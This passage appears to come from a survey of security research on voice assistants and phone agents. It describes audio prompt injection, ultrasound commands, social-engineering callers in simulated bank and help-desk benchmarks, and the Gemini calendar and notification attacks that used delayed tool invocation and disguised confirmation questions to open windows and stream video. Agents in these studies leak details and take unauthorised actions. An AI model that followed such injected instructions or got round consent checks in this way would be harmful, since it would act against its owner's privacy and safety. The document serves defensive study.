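The system blocks the request only if the remainder is loud enough, appears to come from someone else and contains meaningful speech. It doesn't need a stored sample of the owner's voice, so guests can use the agent too.

The paper reports detection rates of up to 96% for CADV, but that is the best case, not the share of attacks the defence stops overall. CADV reduced the average attack success rate across the ten methods from about 49% to 14%. DolphinAttack still succeeded in 34% of cases, the highest remaining rate in the table, even though the paper lists it among the attacks that CADV detects especially well. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, two defences that only added text instructions for the model reduced attacks less than CADV did.

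The system wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests when the background noise came from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family kitchen at dinnertime may be more like the meeting room than the park. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but a spoken question would have the weakness that the Echo attack exposed.

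CADV also does less than an owner needs, because it looks for a second source but does not establish what either speaker may command. A stranger who speaks while the owner is silent, or who is alone on a phone line, leaves no second voice to detect. The researchers acknowledge that replaying or cloning the user's own voice could also defeat the comparison.

### Attacks that need the model's internals

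*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack that exploits how a model processes sound instead of talking over the user. Software makes many small changes to an ordinary clip of speech, music or other sound, keeping those that push the model towards a response the attacker has chosen. The altered clip contains no spoken command, and a listener hears something like a slight echo.

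To calculate useful changes, the attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters. The software minimises a total made up of three parts:

total = L_adv + α × L_pen + β × L_att

L_adv measures how far the model is from producing the chosen response, and L_pen measures how far the clip departs from a natural echo. L_att penalises the clip if the model gives it too little attention compared with the rest of the conversation. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The attacker cannot know what the user will ask, so the researchers optimised each clip with 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others.

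The attacks' average success rate across the types of misbehaviour was 79% to 96% on 13 openly available models, though one of them, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant. For the three models that could use tools, Chen, Wang and colleagues calculated success by multiplying three rates: how often the model called the tool, how often the call had a valid format, and how often it then ran with the right details. One attack told the model to list the owner's calendar events and email them to the attacker. It succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox but 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. Asking helped, but it was a tendency of the model rather than an enforced permission check, and the email still went out in most trials.

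An attacker may not need access to the exact model a company runs. Audio clips that worked on downloadable models also caused tool misuse in 58% of tests on a Microsoft service and in 65% and 41% of tests on two Mistral AI services. These rates do not indicate how a finished product would respond, because the researchers supplied the tools themselves and chose clips that had already worked on the downloadable models. Still, the results show that keeping a deployed model's files private gives limited protection when a closely related model can be downloaded.

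AudioHijack requires more technical access than *Piggybacking on Perception* but less physical presence. The altered clip could arrive as a meeting recording or an online video that the owner asks the agent to summarise. The researchers supplied the clips digitally and did not test them on household devices.

Defences that relied on the model's own judgement did poorly. Warning the model about hidden instructions had little effect on most types of attack, and asking it to review its responses caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that examined the model's attention caught 93% with few false alarms, but only 69% when the attacker adapted the clips to evade it. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model usually lacks.

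### What survives a phone line

*Piggybacking on Perception* and the AudioHijack study did not test their attacks over phone calls. Whether a hidden signal would survive a call depends partly on how the call encodes sound. G.711, a long-established standard for digital calls, samples sound 8,000 times a second. Sampling can capture frequencies only up to half its rate, so a G.711 call carries nothing above 4 kHz. That removes the ultrasound of DolphinAttack and the 16–22 kHz signals of NUIT. A news article, *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, lists voice calls among the ways to deliver NUIT, but this could not work over G.711. Some internet calls use codecs (methods of compressing sound) that can carry a wider range of frequencies.

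The phone line's narrow bandwidth may not protect an honest caller from a nearby attacker. The caller's microphone could convert ultrasound into ordinary speech before the phone network removes anything above 4 kHz, and the voice agent would then receive the hidden command as part of the call. This follows from the physics of DolphinAttack, but the phone's noise reduction might interfere, and the studies above did not test this attack.

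Compression is a separate obstacle to small changes like those in AudioHijack, because codecs save space by discarding detail that people barely hear. *ADAGIO* (2018) reports that compressing audio with MP3 or AMR, a codec for mobile calls, largely removed hidden changes that the attacker had not designed to survive compression. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes Speex, an internet-call codec, as a defence for the same reason.

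Audio compression now looks like a weaker defence. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) altered audio inside a codec's compressed representation, so that the changes fell in the parts of the sound that codecs preserve. They also optimised the audio against several levels of Opus compression, which is common in internet calls. In a simulated banking call at 64 kilobits per second, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 24% for a conventional attack with the same preparation. Stronger compression still reduced the success rate, which on another model fell from 82% without compression to 36% at 16 kilobits per second in the banking scenario.

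About 88% of the energy in these changes to the audio lay below 4 kHz, so they could plausibly survive an ordinary phone line. Roh and colleagues include the phone codec G.711 in their description of the threat, but they tested Opus, MP3 and AAC instead. They counted an attack as successful when the model produced the attacker's chosen text, and did not check whether a tool then acted on it. The attacker needed access to the model's internals, and audio made for one model did not work on the other two.

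Researchers have sent other kinds of altered speech through real phone networks. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes audio that kept surveillance software from transcribing a call correctly, even over a mobile network. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reports that changes designed to fool checks for fake voices also survived transmission. These results show that a phone network does not reliably remove malicious changes to audio, but they do not show that a hidden command can make a voice agent use a tool.

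The overlaid foreign-language and dialect instructions seem the most likely to survive a phone call, because phone networks are designed to carry intelligible speech. They remain untested over a call, where the codec might blur two simultaneous voices together. An attacker who phones a voice agent directly would have little reason to use any of these disguises, since no one else is usually on the line to hear the instructions.

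## Tests of callers who talk a voice agent into forbidden actions

A stranger can attack a voice agent just by talking to it over the phone, without using hidden signals. The caller might claim to be the owner's brother, invent an emergency, or call back with a better story after a refusal. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested such attacks on simulated phone agents with working tools. It found that limiting what an agent can read stopped some attacks completely but did much less against others.

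### Three simulated organisations

Li and colleagues built agents for a bank call centre, a company's IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher. The bank agent could check balances, transfer money, freeze accounts and request higher credit limits. The IT agent could reset passwords and run system commands, and the dispatcher could change delivery addresses and create new shipments. All three had to verify a caller's identity before helping.

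GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the attacker's side of each conversation, and a synthetic voice spoke it. The attacker adapted to the agent's replies and had up to ten turns to reach one of five goals:

- Authentication bypass: get account information or an account action without passing the identity check.
- Privacy leakage: get personal details, such as an email address or date of birth.
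- Privilege escalation: get powers beyond those the caller is entitled to, such as a higher credit limit.
- Data poisoning: get the agent to accept false information that affects what it does later.
- Resource abuse: use up the agent's time on requests unrelated to its job.

The attacker played five characters, including an impatient customer, a confused elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. For each goal, the attacker made ten calls as each character, for a total of 50 calls per goal and 250 for each of the seven models tested. GPT-4o then judged from the transcripts which attacks had succeeded.

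Li and colleagues ran the tests with two kinds of database access. Direct access let the agent read the records itself, while query-only access allowed it only to send questions to software that held the records and returned limited answers. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, with direct access before the arrow and query-only access after it.

| Model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
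|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 → 0 | 16.8 → 0 | 9.5 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 8.4 | 62.6 → 58.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6 → 0 | 18.4 → 0 | 10.6 → 8.4 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 67.4 → 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 14.4 → 10.2 | 11.2 → 12.4 | 57.8 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 → 0 | 13.6 → 0 | 8.4 → 6.0 | 6.2 → 9.2 | 43.4 → 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 → 0 | 15.2 → 0 | 6.4 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 7.2 | 36.8 → 48.0 |
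| Qwen2 Audio | 18.0 → 0 | 27.8 → 0 | 27.8 → 14.8 | 18.8 → 15.2 | 71.8 → 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni | 16.4 → 0 | 20.8 → 0 | 24.4 → 12.4 | 17.6 → 13.2 | 54.4 → 44.8 |

The highest rate of authentication bypass in the paper's main results is 18.0%. The paper's text gives the highest rate as 20.8%, but that figure comes from a separate run with Grok 4.1 as the attacker.

### Why query-only access stopped two attacks

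The zeros probably reflect how the tools work more than how well the models resisted. A model that can read the records can see the correct security answer, and a caller can try to talk it into revealing or ignoring that answer. Without the records, the bank agent has to pass the caller's answer to a function called `authenticate_user`, which returns a session token if the answer is right. The account functions require that token, so a caller who persuades the model still can't use them without the right answer. Privacy leakage has a similar explanation. None of the bank's functions returns an email address or date of birth, so an agent limited to them had no such details to reveal.

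The 0% result for authentication does not cover callers who guess the right security answer. The judge counted a bypass only if the agent acted without valid authentication, and a caller who guessed correctly would receive a valid token. The bank asks for a phone number and one security answer, such as a pet's name or city of birth, which a relative or former partner might well know.

Privilege escalation was less common with query-only access but still occurred. In every test except authentication bypass, the attacker had valid credentials and could pass the identity check. After that, the main obstacle was the model's judgement, and the bank agent had little guidance. It was instructed never to refuse to help and was given no maximum credit limit, while the credit-limit function could approve requests automatically in a special test mode. The 3.2% to 14.8% success rates therefore partly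 reflect a missing permission boundary. If the bank's software had rejected any increase above a fixed amount, an attacker could not have obtained one just by persuading the model.

In a household, this attacker would be like a lodger who is allowed to turn on the lights but not to hear the owner's messages. Correctly recognising the lodger's voice does not stop the lodger from asking for things they aren't allowed, such as those messages.

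The success rate of data poisoning rose for the five OpenAI and Google models and fell for the two Qwen models. Li and colleagues describe the rates as similar in the two versions and do not explain the rise. It may have occurred because an agent that cannot read a record cannot notice when a caller contradicts it, or it may be due to chance. On 50 calls, GPT-4o's increase from 4.8% to 8.4% would amount to fewer than two extra successes.

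Resource abuse had the highest success rates, from 44.8% to 71.2% with query-only access, but it was the mildest failure. The judge counted an attack as successful if the agent told a joke, solved a maths problem or talked about the weather. That matters to someone paying for the call by the minute, but it doesn't show that the same callers could have moved money. The rates rose for some models and fell for others when the level of database access changed, and that access has no obvious bearing on whether an agent will tell a joke.

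### Human callers

Li and colleagues also had three people make the calls, again with a limit of ten turns. The people bypassed authentication more often than the synthetic callers did against all seven models, by 3.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Their success rate was 13.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.0% against Qwen2 Audio. Li and colleagues think people are better at improvising when an agent asks them to prove who they are. For the other four goals, people did better against some models and worse against others.

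Three people are too few to show what a practised fraudster could do, and they called only agents with direct access. Nobody tested whether a person could get past the query-only version. If the explanation above is right, knowing the pet's name would help a caller do so, but speaking persuasively should not.

The attacker's character made a difference of only a few percentage points on average, as did letting the attacker switch characters during a call. Male and female voices got similar results. Replacing GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 as the attacker changed individual rates, but the most vulnerable models stayed largely the same. An owner would therefore gain little from training an agent to spot one type of manipulative caller.

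### Problems with counts and transcripts

The published rates do not fit the design Li and colleagues describe. With 50 calls per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but a reported rate of 3.2% would be 1.6 calls. It is therefore unclear how many calls each rate is based on. If it was about 50, a measured rate of 3.2% would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 12%. Small differences between models mean little with that much uncertainty, but the drop to zero for all seven models is too consistent to dismiss.

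The attacker's instructions also listed the bank's functions, which most strangers wouldn't know. GPT-4o was the attacker, the judge and one of the models under test.

A more serious weakness is that the judge read only transcripts. A caller might hear "your limit is now £10,000" when no tool call had changed anything, or hear a refusal after the change had gone through. Wang and colleagues point to earlier tests in which a model refused a harmful request in words but carried it out through a tool call. They recommend recording the proposed action, the permission decision and the executed action separately. Kele Xu and colleagues similarly criticise existing tool tests, many of which show that a model produced a correct call but not that anyone had authorised it or that it worked.

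Checking the final result can miss an unauthorised step. In the shared-agent tests by Lin and colleagues, between 39% and 62% of conversations with exactly one unauthorised tool call still met every requirement for the outcome. When the researchers also required no unauthorised calls, the success rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live fell from 65.0% to 46.8%. The simulated users in these tests were not trying to attack the agent.

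### Newer voice agents on simulated calls

In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) addressed the transcript problem by giving their judge the tool calls and returned data as well as the conversation. They simulated a bank's card service and ran 3,300 spoken calls with 11 commercial and open-source voice systems. The agent could look up a customer, find a card, change its status, order a replacement and update a delivery. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the caller pressured the agent to break a rule.

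Each scenario produced 33 calls, three for each system. Agents handled blunt attempts to get around the identity check well:

| What the caller did | Calls the agent handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Tried a branch-manager bypass | 33 of 33 |
| Applied pressure as a bank employee | 32 of 33 |
| Spoke a prompt injection | 32 of 33 |
| Claimed an earlier check had already verified them | 29 of 33 |
| Asked which identity detail was wrong | 13 of 33 |
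| Kept failing the identity check | 11 of 33 |
| Fished for the name or address on file | 11 of 33 |
| Pushed impatiently past the offer to freeze the card | 13 of 33 |
| Demanded a replacement without the freeze | 1 of 33 |

The confidentiality failures are more worrying than they look. When an agent refuses a request by saying "the name is right but the address isn't," it tells the caller what to fix before the next call.

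The last two rows cover the bank's rule that agents must offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Agents usually broke this rule when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, and nearly always did when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze. A household agent with a written instruction to ask for confirmation before unlocking the door could plausibly skip that step for an impatient caller.

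Six of the 11 systems used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the 33 calls are less varied than they might seem. Among the other systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 handled 69.8% of the adversarial calls correctly and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live handled 84.4%. The judge was again a language model, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The researchers all work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform.

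The agent in these calls could look up an account before the caller passed the identity check, and only its written instructions barred it from disclosing the details. For a second test, described in *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) moved that rule into the software. Their simulated energy company's tools blocked all access to an account until the caller passed the check. After a failed attempt, the tool did not show the agent which detail was wrong, and three failures blocked further attempts. Tools called after the check used the verified account, regardless of the account number the model supplied.

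This test covered 14 voice systems, including GPT-Live, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice. The agents kept to the access rule in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict. The difference from the first test is consistent with the Aegis result that an agent cannot leak information its tools never give it, but this is not a controlled comparison. The callers in this second test wanted help with their bills and were not trying to break in. An agent could also pass by never verifying anyone and disclosing nothing, and the software accepted names that only sounded alike.

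The same calls show that a conversation can sound successful even when the agent has failed. The simulated caller, which could hear the agent but not see its actions, considered 2,072 calls successful. The judge, which could see the tool results, marked 1,122 of those as failures. Most were failures to help the caller, not successful attacks, but a judge that sees only the transcript can make the same mistake.

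### Stronger models and persistent users

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are well behind the models that companies sell in late 2026, but better models do not seem to have solved the problem, at least in text. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated online shop with 33 tools. The agents' written policy explicitly prohibited every action the attacker wanted, which avoids the ambiguity over credit limits in Aegis. GPT-5.6 Sol played the attacker, which could not see the policy or the tools and had to find weak points through conversation. The researchers scored the tool calls and the final state of the database.

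The failure rate was 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Aegis, because they include conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete a permitted alternative. A simpler attacker, with the same goals but no prepared story or tactics, produced lower failure rates of 11.8%, 20.3% and 22.2%, respectively.

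Attacks succeeded even more often when the user made an honest request first. The user asked for something permitted, such as naming a person to collect an order, and then, in the same conversation, for something unrelated and forbidden, such as moving a gift-card balance to a new email address. Failure rates rose to 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and to just over 50% for the other two. Across all six models, the average increase was 17 percentage points. Longer conversations do not seem to explain the increase, since attacks of similar length without the honest request succeeded less often. Sending two of the models the full policy again before the attack made almost no difference.

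Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport. Whatever the cause, a phone agent may be easier to manipulate soon after it has helped the caller with something harmless.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to speech. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that voice agents kept only 30–45% of the task performance of the best text models when tested with background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions. This drop in performance could hinder an attacker too, but it could also help one if the agent mishears a detail that would have exposed the lie.

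### Fifty calls

A low success rate protects an owner less when a caller can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With query-only access, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of privilege escalation, at 3.2%. If calls are independent, an attacker who made 50 at that rate would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.968⁵⁰). The chance would pass 50% after 22 calls, or after five at Qwen2 Audio's rate of 14.8%.

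The calculation assumes that the 3.2% rate is accurate. The chance that at least one of 50 calls succeeds would be about 40% if the true rate were near 1%, and almost 100% if it were near 12%.

Real attempts are also unlikely to be independent, partly because a published rate can combine easy and hard targets. Li and colleagues give a single rate for the bank, help desk and dispatcher together. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks succeeded in 9.6% of calls to the help desk and never worked on the other two, which also averages 3.2%. At least one of 50 calls to the help desk would almost certainly succeed, while 50 calls to the bank would all fail. An attacker who picked one of the three at random and called it 50 times would succeed about a third of the time, not the 80% expected if attempts were independent.

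The VAmoS results suggest that some weaknesses are nearly constant and others vary from call to call. Demanding a replacement card without a freeze worked almost every time, while the branch-manager bypass never worked, so repeating it word for word would probably fail again. But in the energy-company test, which ran each task three times, the typical system had mixed results on 45 of the 100 tasks, passing on some runs and failing on others. Some of that variation came from changes in background noise, so calling back from a quieter room might also change the result.

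Attackers can also learn between calls. If the agent reveals which identity detail was wrong, the attacker knows what to correct before calling again. The bank agent in Aegis ends a call after two wrong security answers, but someone who calls back may get two more guesses unless the software counts wrong answers across calls. The owner can respond too, by blocking a number or taking the agent offline after several suspicious calls. The 80% figure is therefore too low if attackers learn between calls and too high if the owner intervenes.

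Researchers can avoid the independence assumption by measuring repeated attempts directly. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a text-only test of persuasive users, reports attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. The single-attempt rates were 20.0% for an agent without the added policy checks and 12.5% and 8.7% for two systems that had them. The system with the 8.7% rate also had the lowest rate at every number of attempts tested. It required evidence from a tool, not just the user's word, before an action could go ahead.

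### Calls to real phone agents

Even the VAmoS Bench calls went over an internet connection rather than a phone network. They carried audio at 24,000 samples a second, three times the rate of a standard G.711 phone call.

Security consultants have started testing voice agents over real phone lines. Willie Zhang of the security company ProCircular built an open-source tool that calls an agent, speaks an attack in a synthetic voice, transcribes the answer and searches the transcript for signs of success. In the abstract of his talk, *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang asks whether an agent can be made to read out its hidden instructions or disclose information about other callers. ProCircular (2026) announced the talk for 8 August at DEF CON 34, an annual hacking conference. Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives a success rate or names a product that failed. Because the tool relies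 on transcripts, it can detect a spoken disclosure more reliably than an unauthorised tool call.

Brian Cardinale of SecureCoders gave a similar talk at the RVAsec security conference in June. He built VoiceGoat, a deliberately vulnerable voice agent for testers to practise on. The summary of *I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything* (Cardinale, 2026) lists manipulated transcription, keypad tones, instructions in the audio and an emotional tone of voice as ways to attack a phone agent. It gives no success rates either. Keypad tones are worth testing separately because the simulated callers in Aegis and VAmoS attacked through conversation, and a phone agent may handle key presses in different software from speech.

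## Attacks demonstrated on products in use

In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that attackers could manipulate Gemini, Google's assistant for phones, the web and the home, through text in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The text could make Gemini operate devices in an apartment and stream video of the user. They tested the attacks on the released product with its safeguards switched on, rather than on simulated tools.

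### From an invitation to an open window

The attacker needs the owner's email address to send a calendar invitation, and writes the malicious instruction in its title in plain English. The owner may never see it. According to *Attacks on Gemini*, an explainer from the security company Kaspersky, Gemini processed all events but displayed and read out only the first five unless the owner pressed "Show more".

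Gemini already had some protection against this. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts specialised agents, such as those for Google Calendar and Google Home. These agents cannot start one another, and each keeps its working material private and returns only its output to the orchestrator. An instruction in a calendar event therefore could not directly start the agent that controls the windows.

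The calendar agent's output could still contain the attacker's text, however. Nassi and colleagues combined this with delayed tool invocation, in which an injected instruction waits for a later, harmless reply from the user before triggering a tool. The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title tells Gemini to open the windows when the owner next says something like "thanks".
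2. The owner asks Gemini what is on the calendar.
3. The calendar agent reads the events and returns the title to the orchestrator, including the instruction.
4. Gemini lists the events, and the owner says "thanks".
5. The orchestrator treats this as the signal and starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes an attack in which Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, and the user's "no" started a Zoom video call. Almost any reply could trigger such an attack.

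Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, demonstrated delayed tool invocation against Gemini in February 2024. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a later post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains why it works. Gemini generally did not use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, but when the user replied, it treated the delayed action as something the user had just asked for.

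Delayed instructions also defeat a design called plan-then-execute, in which an agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside content and cannot revise the plan afterwards. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the delayed instruction does not change the current plan and takes effect in a later step. This is possible because the design protects only one request at a time, while the attacker's text stays in the conversation.

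Brodt and colleagues also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the injected instruction is one the model would normally follow, such as to open a window. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives little protection against such instructions.

Google and the researchers disagree about how easily a stranger's invitation would reach a calendar. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations. The researchers replied that some of the attacks, including the Zoom attack, had also worked through an email subject or a document title. The dispute matters most for the home-device attacks, because the published versions used calendar invitations.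 Under the stricter settings, an attacker who has already corresponded with the calendar's owner would have a better chance than a stranger. The researchers include spouses, bosses and former friends among the plausible attackers.

### Fourteen scenarios and their scores

Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. Short-term context poisoning changes Gemini's responses during one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning alters the stored memory it uses in later ones. Tool misuse uses an agent's tools to harm the user, for example by deleting calendar events. In automatic agent invocation, text that one agent reads causes the orchestrator to start another, as in the window attack. Automatic app invocation, which worked only on Android, opens other apps such as Zoom or the web browser.

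The researchers did not carry out all 14 attacks. They cited Rehberger's work for the memory attack because he had already demonstrated it. They did not demonstrate the worm, which would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them, but argued that it was possible based on the data theft they had demonstrated.

The researchers scored each scenario with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They rated the impact on safety, privacy, finances and daily operations on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and the worst of these ratings generally determined the overall impact. Likelihood depended on six factors: the attacker's expertise, equipment, knowledge and preparation time, the window of opportunity, and how much the victim had to do. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

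For the window attack, they rated the impacts as follows:

- Operations: minor, because the owner can close the windows again.
- Finances: negligible.
- Safety: severe, because a burglar could climb in.
- Privacy: critical, because someone could photograph the people inside.

The overall impact was therefore critical. They judged that a graduate with a laptop and the victim's email address could prepare the attack in less than a day and use it at any time. The victim would only have to do something routine, such as asking about upcoming meetings. They therefore considered the attack "very likely", which, combined with its critical impact, made it a critical risk.

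They then rescored the attack as if Gemini had the defences they proposed. One defence was to compare what Gemini would do with and without the outside content, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. They judged that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. On their scale, where lower numbers mean a harder attack, expertise and equipment each scored 1, and knowledge and preparation time each scored 0. The window of opportunity stayed at 3 and the victim's part at 2. They now rated the attack "unlikely", which lowered the risk from critical to medium even though the impact was unchanged.

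| Outcome | Overall impact | Risk without the defences | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stream video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Steal emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Spread a worm | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phish for passwords or card numbers | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Steal meeting details | Severe | Very high | Medium |
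| Make Gemini speak abuse | Moderate | High | Low |
| Turn on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switch the lights | Moderate | High | Low |
| Locate the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Send spam | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Delete or add calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Download a file to the phone | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Plant false information in memory | Negligible | Low | Very low |

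Phishing ranks below the other critical-impact scenarios because the victim also has to type in the details.

The study's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. In its table, 10 of the 14 scenarios have that rating, or 71%. A figure of 73% would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because the researchers counted the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email. The difference is small, but the percentage describes a list the researchers drew up, and splitting one scenario in two changes it.

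A score of "very likely" measures how little an attacker needs. It does not include how many people would try or how often an attempt would work, so it could be correct even if prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare", as Wen told Wired.

Some of the impact ratings also depend on the home. In the Tel Aviv apartment that Wired describes, smart shutters on four windows rolled up. Raising a shutter exposes the room to view, which fits the critical privacy rating, but a burglar would still have to get through the glass. Kaspersky lists opening doors as a possible effect, although neither this study nor its sequel reports opening or unlocking one.

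### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare fixes. In a statement on the project site of Nassi and colleagues, Google says it made these changes before the researchers went public:

- Gemini asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or devices.
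- It does more to detect and remove suspicious web addresses.
- A classifier, a model trained to recognise malicious instructions, filters the content that Gemini reads.

Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that its defences held, but it published no success rates. In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product.

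According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than 12 months after reporting the underlying technique, delayed tool invocation. Google assessed the memory attack as low in both likelihood and impact. That was reasonable for a false note in one person's saved information, and Nassi and colleagues also rated that scenario low. But the technique could invoke other tools, and a rating based on the memory tool did not reflect the risk once Gemini could operate a boiler.

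### A "yes" to a question the user did not understand

Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, then tried to get past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes attacks through message notifications. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud, including the text of messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or SMS. Anyone who can make a message appear on the phone can therefore add text to Gemini's conversation. This route is open to more attackers than calendar invitations, which a calendar may accept only from known senders.

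Yair first tried the old method, an instruction to open the window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused every time. It did open the window when the injected text made it ask, "Do you want to open the window?" and the user replied "yes". Yair inferred that a security check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission. The Hacker News points out that this inference is based on testing Gemini from the outside. Google has not described the check.

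If Yair is right, the attacker has to make the check detect a request for permission while the user hears something harmless. Yair calls this fake context alignment and found two ways to do it.

In one attack on a user who did not know Chinese, Gemini asked in Chinese whether to open the window, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who mistook the Chinese for a glitch would answer the English question, and the confirmation check would treat the "yes" as permission to open the window.

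The other method relied on Gemini skipping the text of clickable links when it read a response aloud. Gemini could say that there had been an error and ask whether the user was still there, while a link on the screen contained the question about the window. Someone driving would hear only the first question. Yair also combined the two methods by hiding the Chinese question in such a link.

With this apparent consent, Yair could again control windows, lights and a boiler. He could also use features that SafeBreach had failed to reach in earlier attempts. Gemini saved a false name for the user to its long-term memory, which applies across the user's devices, and scheduled a task to read out recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach suspects that Google had protected these features more strictly. If that protection relied on the user's consent, an attacker who could fake consent could also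 use the most protected features.

Some of the attacks needed no tool call, so limits on tools would not prevent them. Yair made Gemini announce a fake message from the user's manager. The attacker did not need to know a name, because the injected text could instruct Gemini to use the first real sender it found among the notifications. Making the assistant speak someone else's words seems to be the easiest of the things an owner might worry about, since the assistant speaks any text it reads.

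SafeBreach reported the attacks on August 17, 2025, the month the first study appeared. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated them. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users didn't need to install anything. According to The Hacker News, users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting its Utilities app or withdrawing the Google app's notification permission.

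In the sequel, Yair found the bypass by trial and error, using ordinary sentences. This weakens the first study's forecast that an attacker would need months of work and a cluster of graphics processors, though it was not a direct test because Google had not necessarily adopted every defence in the forecast. Attackers may also find a way around the November fix. SafeBreach credits it to a better content classifier, but Google had already added a classifier after the first study, and Yair's messages got past the defences in place at the time. SafeBreach reports no change to the consent check or to how Gemini reads links aloud. Kaspersky also expects that new ways around the defences could appear.

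### Why speech makes this easier

A delayed attack needs the user to reply. In a text chat, the user can read the answer and close the window, but a voice assistant keeps the conversation going. When Gemini asks a question, it reopens the microphone and waits for a reply. SafeBreach used this to get several replies from one user, which made multi-step attacks easier.

People also tend to have notifications read aloud when they can't look at the phone, such as when driving, and so are least likely to notice that the screen shows a different question.

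The deeper problem is that the loudspeaker may not play all the text Gemini produces, and the user may not understand everything it plays. In Yair's attacks, the check appears to have relied on the text, which differed from what the user heard. Someone reading the conversation afterwards would see a question about the window followed by the owner's "yes", and might reasonably conclude that the owner had agreed.

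Recognising the speaker would not have prevented the mistake, because it was the owner who was talking to the assistant. The mistake was about what the owner had agreed to. Wang and colleagues' definition of a security failure would not cover it, because the definition takes the requested operation as given.

The "yes" in Yair's attack comes from the user, unlike the one that attackers played to the Amazon Echo in *Alexa versus Alexa*, so the attack is harder to detect. A confirmation is useful only if the user is asked the same question that the software is checking. This is one reason to have fixed software ask the question instead of the model.

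### An internet call, not a telephone call

In both Gemini studies, an attack made the phone join a Zoom meeting, a video call over the internet. No demonstration in either study dialled a telephone number. Wired's summary that the researchers could "start a call" is accurate, but readers could take it to mean a telephone call.

The Zoom attack opened a web link that launched an app already installed on the phone. The attacker chose the meeting and could watch the user's video there. This is a serious invasion of privacy, but it does not show that Gemini could be made to call a premium-rate number or a stranger. The Echo experiments are more direct evidence for that kind of attack, although they used an assistant that predated Alexa+.

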